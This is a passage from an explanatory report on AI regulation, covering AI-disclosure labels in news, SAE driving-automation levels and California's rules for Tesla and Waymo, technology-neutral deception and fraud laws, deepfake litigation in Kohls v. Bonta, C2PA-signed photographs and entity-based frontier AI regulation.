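Trust scores for lifestyle articles also fell with the detailed version, from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, but scores for political articles did not. Even so, 22 of the 34 readers preferred the detailed disclosure, and several of the others wanted a short label they could click for more. The sample is very small, and the gap between light and heavy use amounts to about two readers in each group. The researchers recruited 40 people and told them all to read the disclosure, but excluded six who had not noticed or read it.

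Trusting News describes a similar format in real newsrooms in *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. In its template, it asked the newsrooms to explain how and why they had used AI and what human oversight they had kept. Altay and Gilardi's readers had wrongly assumed that such oversight was missing.

Finer labels would also change what makers declare. Suppose the news site can choose between "AI-assisted", which costs it €50 in subscriptions, and "AI-generated", which still costs €300. If AI only polished an article, the site will declare the AI use, because €50 is less than the €200 it loses on average by staying silent. Readers then gain information they did not have under the single label.

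If AI drafted the article, the honest label still costs more than silence, but the site has a third option: falsely calling the draft "AI-assisted". Proving how much AI did is harder than proving that someone used it. If the chance of exposure is only 1%, the false label costs €50 + 1% × €5,000 = €100 on average, the cheapest of the three options. The site would then choose the false label, which, judging by *Label Over Logic?*, many readers would take to mean that a person wrote the article.

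## Rules with several levels, and rules that do not ask about AI

A law can avoid some of the problems of a single threshold for AI involvement by setting several thresholds, or by using a trigger that doesn't depend on how much the AI did. Engineers and lawmakers have tried both.

### Six levels of driving

The best-known scale of automation is for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A system's level depends on which tasks its design leaves to the human, not on how much of the driving it does.

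| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system can't cope | "Autonomous vehicle" in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | No |
| 1 | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | No |
| 2 | System does both | Human | Human | No |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when the system requests it | Yes |
| 4 | System, in set conditions | System | System | Yes |
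| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System | Yes |

At Level 2 the driver has to supervise constantly, because the system will miss some hazards. At Level 3 she can stop supervising while the system is on, but she must be ready to take over when it prompts her to or when part of the car plainly fails. SAE International's *J3016* (2018) gives a Level 3 example of a feature that does all the driving in slow, stop-and-go freeway traffic.

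The levels describe roles, so nobody has to measure degrees of involvement. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who ignores the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver, so her neglect doesn't move the car up a level. This is much simpler than deciding whether three corrections to a machine draft amount to a review. But you can't tell from the level what the human did. By the same logic, Cigna's doctors would still have counted as reviewers while spending 1.2 seconds on each claim.

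A system at a higher level isn't necessarily more advanced. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far better technology. The standard therefore pairs each level with the conditions in which the system is meant to work. A law that added duties by level alone would impose more duties on the shuttle than on the car.

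The manufacturer assigns the level. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that, under federal guidance from 2016, the US road safety agency NHTSA would review the manufacturer's choice and tell the company if it disagreed. The SAE J3016 standard is voluntary, but lawmakers can turn its levels into legal categories. California DMV's *Second Modified Regulatory Text*, a draft of the state's new rules, equates "autonomous vehicle" with Levels 3 to 5 and excludes driver assistance that needs a human to control or monitor the car.

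California's six levels therefore create one large jump in duties, between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 3 and above, a manufacturer needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the final rules of April 2026 set stricter requirements for reporting and for the safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough to operate. At Level 2 and below, a carmaker can sell the system to anyone with a driving licence, and the driver is responsible.

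Suppose a Level 2 car needs its driver to step in once every 500 kilometres, and an update improves that to once every 50,000. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would go from correcting the car about 30 times a year to about once every three years. She would probably stop paying close attention, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did with the better AI. The car stays at Level 2 as long as its maker expects her to supervise, and the maker has good reason to keep expecting it, since Level 3 would bring the permit duties and responsibility for the driving.

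A rule with several levels can also increase duties gradually. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, in force since 2021, applies to driving systems at Levels 2 to 5 but requires reports of minor crashes only for Levels 3 to 5. The agency could use the resulting data to decide whether the line between Levels 2 and 3 is in the right place.

### Tesla's two descriptions of one system

Tesla told the California DMV that its most advanced driver-assistance system was a Level 2 feature, which kept it outside the permit rules. But from May 2021, Tesla's marketing called its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". SAE had already advised against the term "self-driving" because people use it for anything from partial assistance to a car without a driver.

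A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2021) agreed with Tesla that the system was functionally driver assistance, because it clearly needed an attentive human. It also called the system "aspirationally" an automated driving system, because the name and the "beta" label showed what Tesla was trying to build, and argued that the state's testing rules should apply. A trigger based on the developer's aim would cover prototypes that a Level 2 classification exempts. But regulators would have to establish what a company intends, and nearly every maker of driver assistance hopes to automate more.

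The DMV accepted that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles and accused Tesla of advertising them as if they could. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years. An administrative law judge sided with the DMV and wrote that the naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and to sell cars in the state for 30 days each. The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025, but it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

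Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). That month Tesla also asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, calling it "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). No ruling on the request has been reported.

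Buyers are suing separately over Tesla's claim that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the order that let thousands of Californians sue together, because the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

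The DMV's order changed what Tesla calls the system in California but not the system's level. In May 2026 the system was still at Level 2, and Tesla had started calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China, according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD 'Tesla Assisted Driving' in China* (2026).

The DMV has far more control over a company above the line. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Effective 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state until the company can show that they detect and respond to such situations. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports similar incidents in May. If a driver using a Level 2 system had entered the same closure, she would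 have been responsible, and the DMV would have had no permit to restrict.

### Deception by any tool

Suppose the picture editor removes the man with the placard from the library photograph by hand, copying bits of pavement over him in ordinary software. This misleads readers as much as an AI edit would, but the AI Act's deep-fake labelling rule doesn't apply because no AI was involved.

The EU's Digital Services Act would treat both pictures alike. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create. Under Article 35(1)(k), one way to do so is to mark prominently any generated or manipulated image, audio or video that meets nearly the same test as a deep fake in the AI Act, and to give users an easy way to flag such material. Point (k) does not mention AI, so it also covers a 2019 video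 of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that somebody had simply slowed down to make her sound drunk.

Under this rule nobody has to find out which tool made a picture, so it matters less that detectors fail on partly edited photographs, and nobody gains by switching from AI to manual editing. Point (k) of Article 35 covers only generated or manipulated files, so a genuine photograph of a crowd from 2015 that someone captions as yesterday's protest falls outside it, although it may deceive more people than a retouched one. Article 35 also lists marking among the measures platforms "may" take, so a platform could argue that it controls the risk in another way.

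Older fraud laws go further and do not depend on the file either. US law punishes anyone who uses electronic communications in a scheme to get money by false pretences. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-made copies of colleagues. The crime would have been the same if actors had impersonated them. Boundary cases in fraud concern intent, since fraud requires that someone meant to deceive. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares, nobody had meant to cheat him, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him in 2024 on the ordinary ground that it had been careless about the accuracy of its information.

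Laws on intimate images published without consent have also moved toward rules that do not depend on whether AI was used. In England and Wales, it is an offence to share an intimate photograph or film that shows, "or appears to show", another person, whether or not it was made with a computer. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 covers both genuine images and "digital forgeries", whether made with AI or other technology. Platforms must remove either kind within 48 hours of a valid request, so they do not have to determine whether an image is genuine.

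Prosecutors under the American act, however, must still establish whether an image is genuine or forged, because the two offences have different elements. For a genuine image, they must show that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy when it was made. A forgery depicts a scene that never happened, so they must show instead that the person did not consent to its publication. A forgery must also be indistinguishable from a genuine picture to a reasonable person, so the offence does not cover an obvious cartoon of a real woman, even if it humiliates her.

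### Whether AI needs its own rules

Supporters of technology-neutral law argue that it treats equal harms equally and does not go out of date when the tools change. It also removes the notch at the point where AI use begins. Neutral terms such as "deceptive" or "appears authentic" tend to be standards in Kaplow's sense, so courts have to decide case by case what they cover. But AI-specific tests need the same kind of judgement, and they also require someone to decide how much AI was involved.

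The main objection to rules that apply whether or not AI is involved is that AI makes old offences so cheap that laws written for a smaller number of them stop working. Suppose one scam call in 1,000 succeeds and brings in €3,000, so the average call brings in €3. If paying a person to make each call costs €4, the scam loses money. If a cloned voice can do it for €0.10, the average profit is €2.90 per call, and a gang can make a million calls. The same fraud law then has to deter far more crime, while still being enforced against one culprit at a time.

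A case from New Hampshire supports both sides. In January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said it took less than twenty minutes and cost a dollar. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which would have been illegal with a human impersonator too. The commission also decided that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial" voice covered AI voices. Old laws were enough to fine Kramer, but they did not prevent the calls. A jury later acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

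The argument from cost is persuasive, but it mainly supports duties on the companies that supply the tools. A voice-cloning service can check whether a speaker has agreed to have their voice copied, but no fraud law requires it to. The argument gives much weaker support for measuring how much of a newspaper article AI wrote, because being cheap to produce doesn't make a partly AI-written article more dangerous. Where the problem is volume, lawmakers could also regulate volume, for example with stricter rules for anyone who places more than 10,000 calls a day, whether a person or an AI is speaking.

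### Compelled labels in American courts

In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech limits a state's power to require labels on political media. The leading case began with a parody video by Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom cited the video when he signed California's AB 2839 in September 2024, according to Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Kohls sued at once.

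AB 2839 restricted deceptive media about candidates around elections. It covered digitally created or altered content that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record, whether or not it was made with AI. Parody was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer saying it had been manipulated. The disclaimer had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video, and it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

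California argued that the law only restricted knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of it in October 2024 while the case continued. He considered the disclaimer compelled speech that would drown out the joke, and noted that people harmed by fakes could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he struck down the whole law on 29 August. He found that it discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). The law applied to fakes likely to harm a candidate but not to flattering ones, which helps explain the finding of viewpoint discrimination.

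A law that discriminates in this way must pass strict scrutiny, meaning the state must show that it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. This is a problem for rules based on effect. A rule against media that deceives voters about a candidate targets the harm precisely, but only by singling out speech for what it depicts. A duty to label every AI-made image applies regardless of what the image shows, so it might face a less demanding standard, but it would also cover a great deal of harmless material.

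Earlier that month, the same judge had struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election posts that users reported. Elon Musk's company X was among the challengers (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). The ruling rested on Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post, so it did not settle whether the constitution allows such a duty. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, according to the *Kohls v. Bonta* page of HLLI, the legal organisation that represents Kohls.

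These decisions come from one trial judge, do not bind other courts, and leave lawmakers several options. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers about who paid for political advertisements, so a modest label on paid campaign advertisements has a better chance of being upheld than one on a private person's joke. Courts also apply a more lenient test when states require sellers to include purely factual information in commercial advertising. A narrow ban on lies about when and where to vote would restrict less protected speech than AB 2839 did. The rulings did not consider laws that require AI providers to add hidden marks, such as California's AI Transparency Act. A court reviewing such a law would have to decide whether metadata is the provider's speech.

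### Signed recordings

Another approach lets people prove that a recording is genuine, so nobody has to mark the fakes. Several companies, including Leica and Sony, sell cameras that can sign photographs under the C2PA standard, and Google's Pixel 10 phones do so by default.

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera computes a *hash*, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the hash, together with details such as the time and device, using a secret key stored in a protected chip. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature against the maker's certificate. Software that supports the standard adds a signed entry to the file's history for each later edit.

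This relies on evidence that honest photographers want to show, so nobody has to prove AI use that a forger wants to hide. It still leaves boundary cases. A camera pointed at an AI-made picture on a good screen will correctly sign the photograph it takes. Phones increasingly use AI while taking photographs. The Pixel 10 Pro, for example, uses a generative model to fill in detail at its highest zoom. The photograph's record can include this, but viewers must still decide whether a distant face sharpened by a model is a photograph of that person. The edit history also raises the question of which changes matter, as the labelling laws do.

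The signature's reliability also depends on the camera's security. In September 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera would sign a picture it had not taken if he combined that picture with another exposure inside the camera. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their proof.

People without devices that sign their recordings may lose the most. Suppose a newsroom receives 500 clips of a protest. Fifty are signed, and nine of the other 450 are fake. If it publishes only signed clips, it avoids nine fakes but discards 441 genuine recordings, most of them presumably from people with older phones. A politician filmed taking a bribe could also dismiss an unsigned video as AI-generated. A signed clip can endanger the person who filmed it if the record reveals where she was or which phone she used, so a witness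 to police violence may have good reason to remove the record.

The harm depends on what people conclude from a missing signature. California's AI Transparency Act will require camera makers to offer users the option to include provenance data, but it does not make unsigned recordings suspect. Courts and platforms could still treat them as suspect without any change in the law. They would have better grounds for treating a signature as evidence that a recording is authentic and a missing signature as no evidence either way, at least until most phones sign by default.

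### Regulating the company

Lawmakers could also regulate companies instead of models that pass a compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. A company could be covered based on its total yearly spending on AI research and development. Its duties would then apply to how it runs the whole business, including how it protects its research from theft and how it uses models that it never releases. Bank regulators similarly supervise the institution as well as its individual loans.

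A rule based on total spending avoids most of the counting problems, such as how to treat distillation and synthetic data. Total spending is also harder to shrink than a single training run. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run for its V3 model at under $6 million but noted that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

The proposal leads to different mistakes, though. In the table, three invented companies face either a model threshold of 10^26 operations or a company threshold of $1 billion a year.

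| Company | Model threshold | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory that spends $6 billion; its best model took 8 × 10^25 operations | Outside | Covered |
| New laboratory that spends $400 million; its only model took 1.5 × 10^26 | Covered | Outside |
| Carmaker that spends $2 billion on driving software and has no general-purpose model | Outside | Covered |

The most serious objection concerns new laboratories, since a dangerous model is no safer when a small company makes it. If a cheap method spread from the leading laboratories, there would be more such cases. One answer is that the largest developers will usually reach new abilities first, so a law that covers them covers the period when least is known about the risks. But this is the same as Heim and Koessler's first-filter argument for compute, and it has the same limit.

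In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, commissioned by Governor Newsom, Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) were wary of thresholds based on general traits of a developer, such as its headcount. Spending on AI fits the purpose better than headcount, but it still covers companies that pose none of the risks in question, such as the carmaker. A law could exclude the carmaker by making a general-purpose model a second condition, but regulators would again have to decide what counts as general.

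A spending threshold also needs accounting rules. These would have to specify whether the full price of chips bought this year and used for five counts immediately, and whether the full salary of an engineer who improves both a search engine and a language model counts. Two separately owned firms that share a model could each stay below $1 billion. The revenue tests in California and New York don't replace a spending threshold, because they apply only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. The large laboratory in the table would therefore have no duties under either law.
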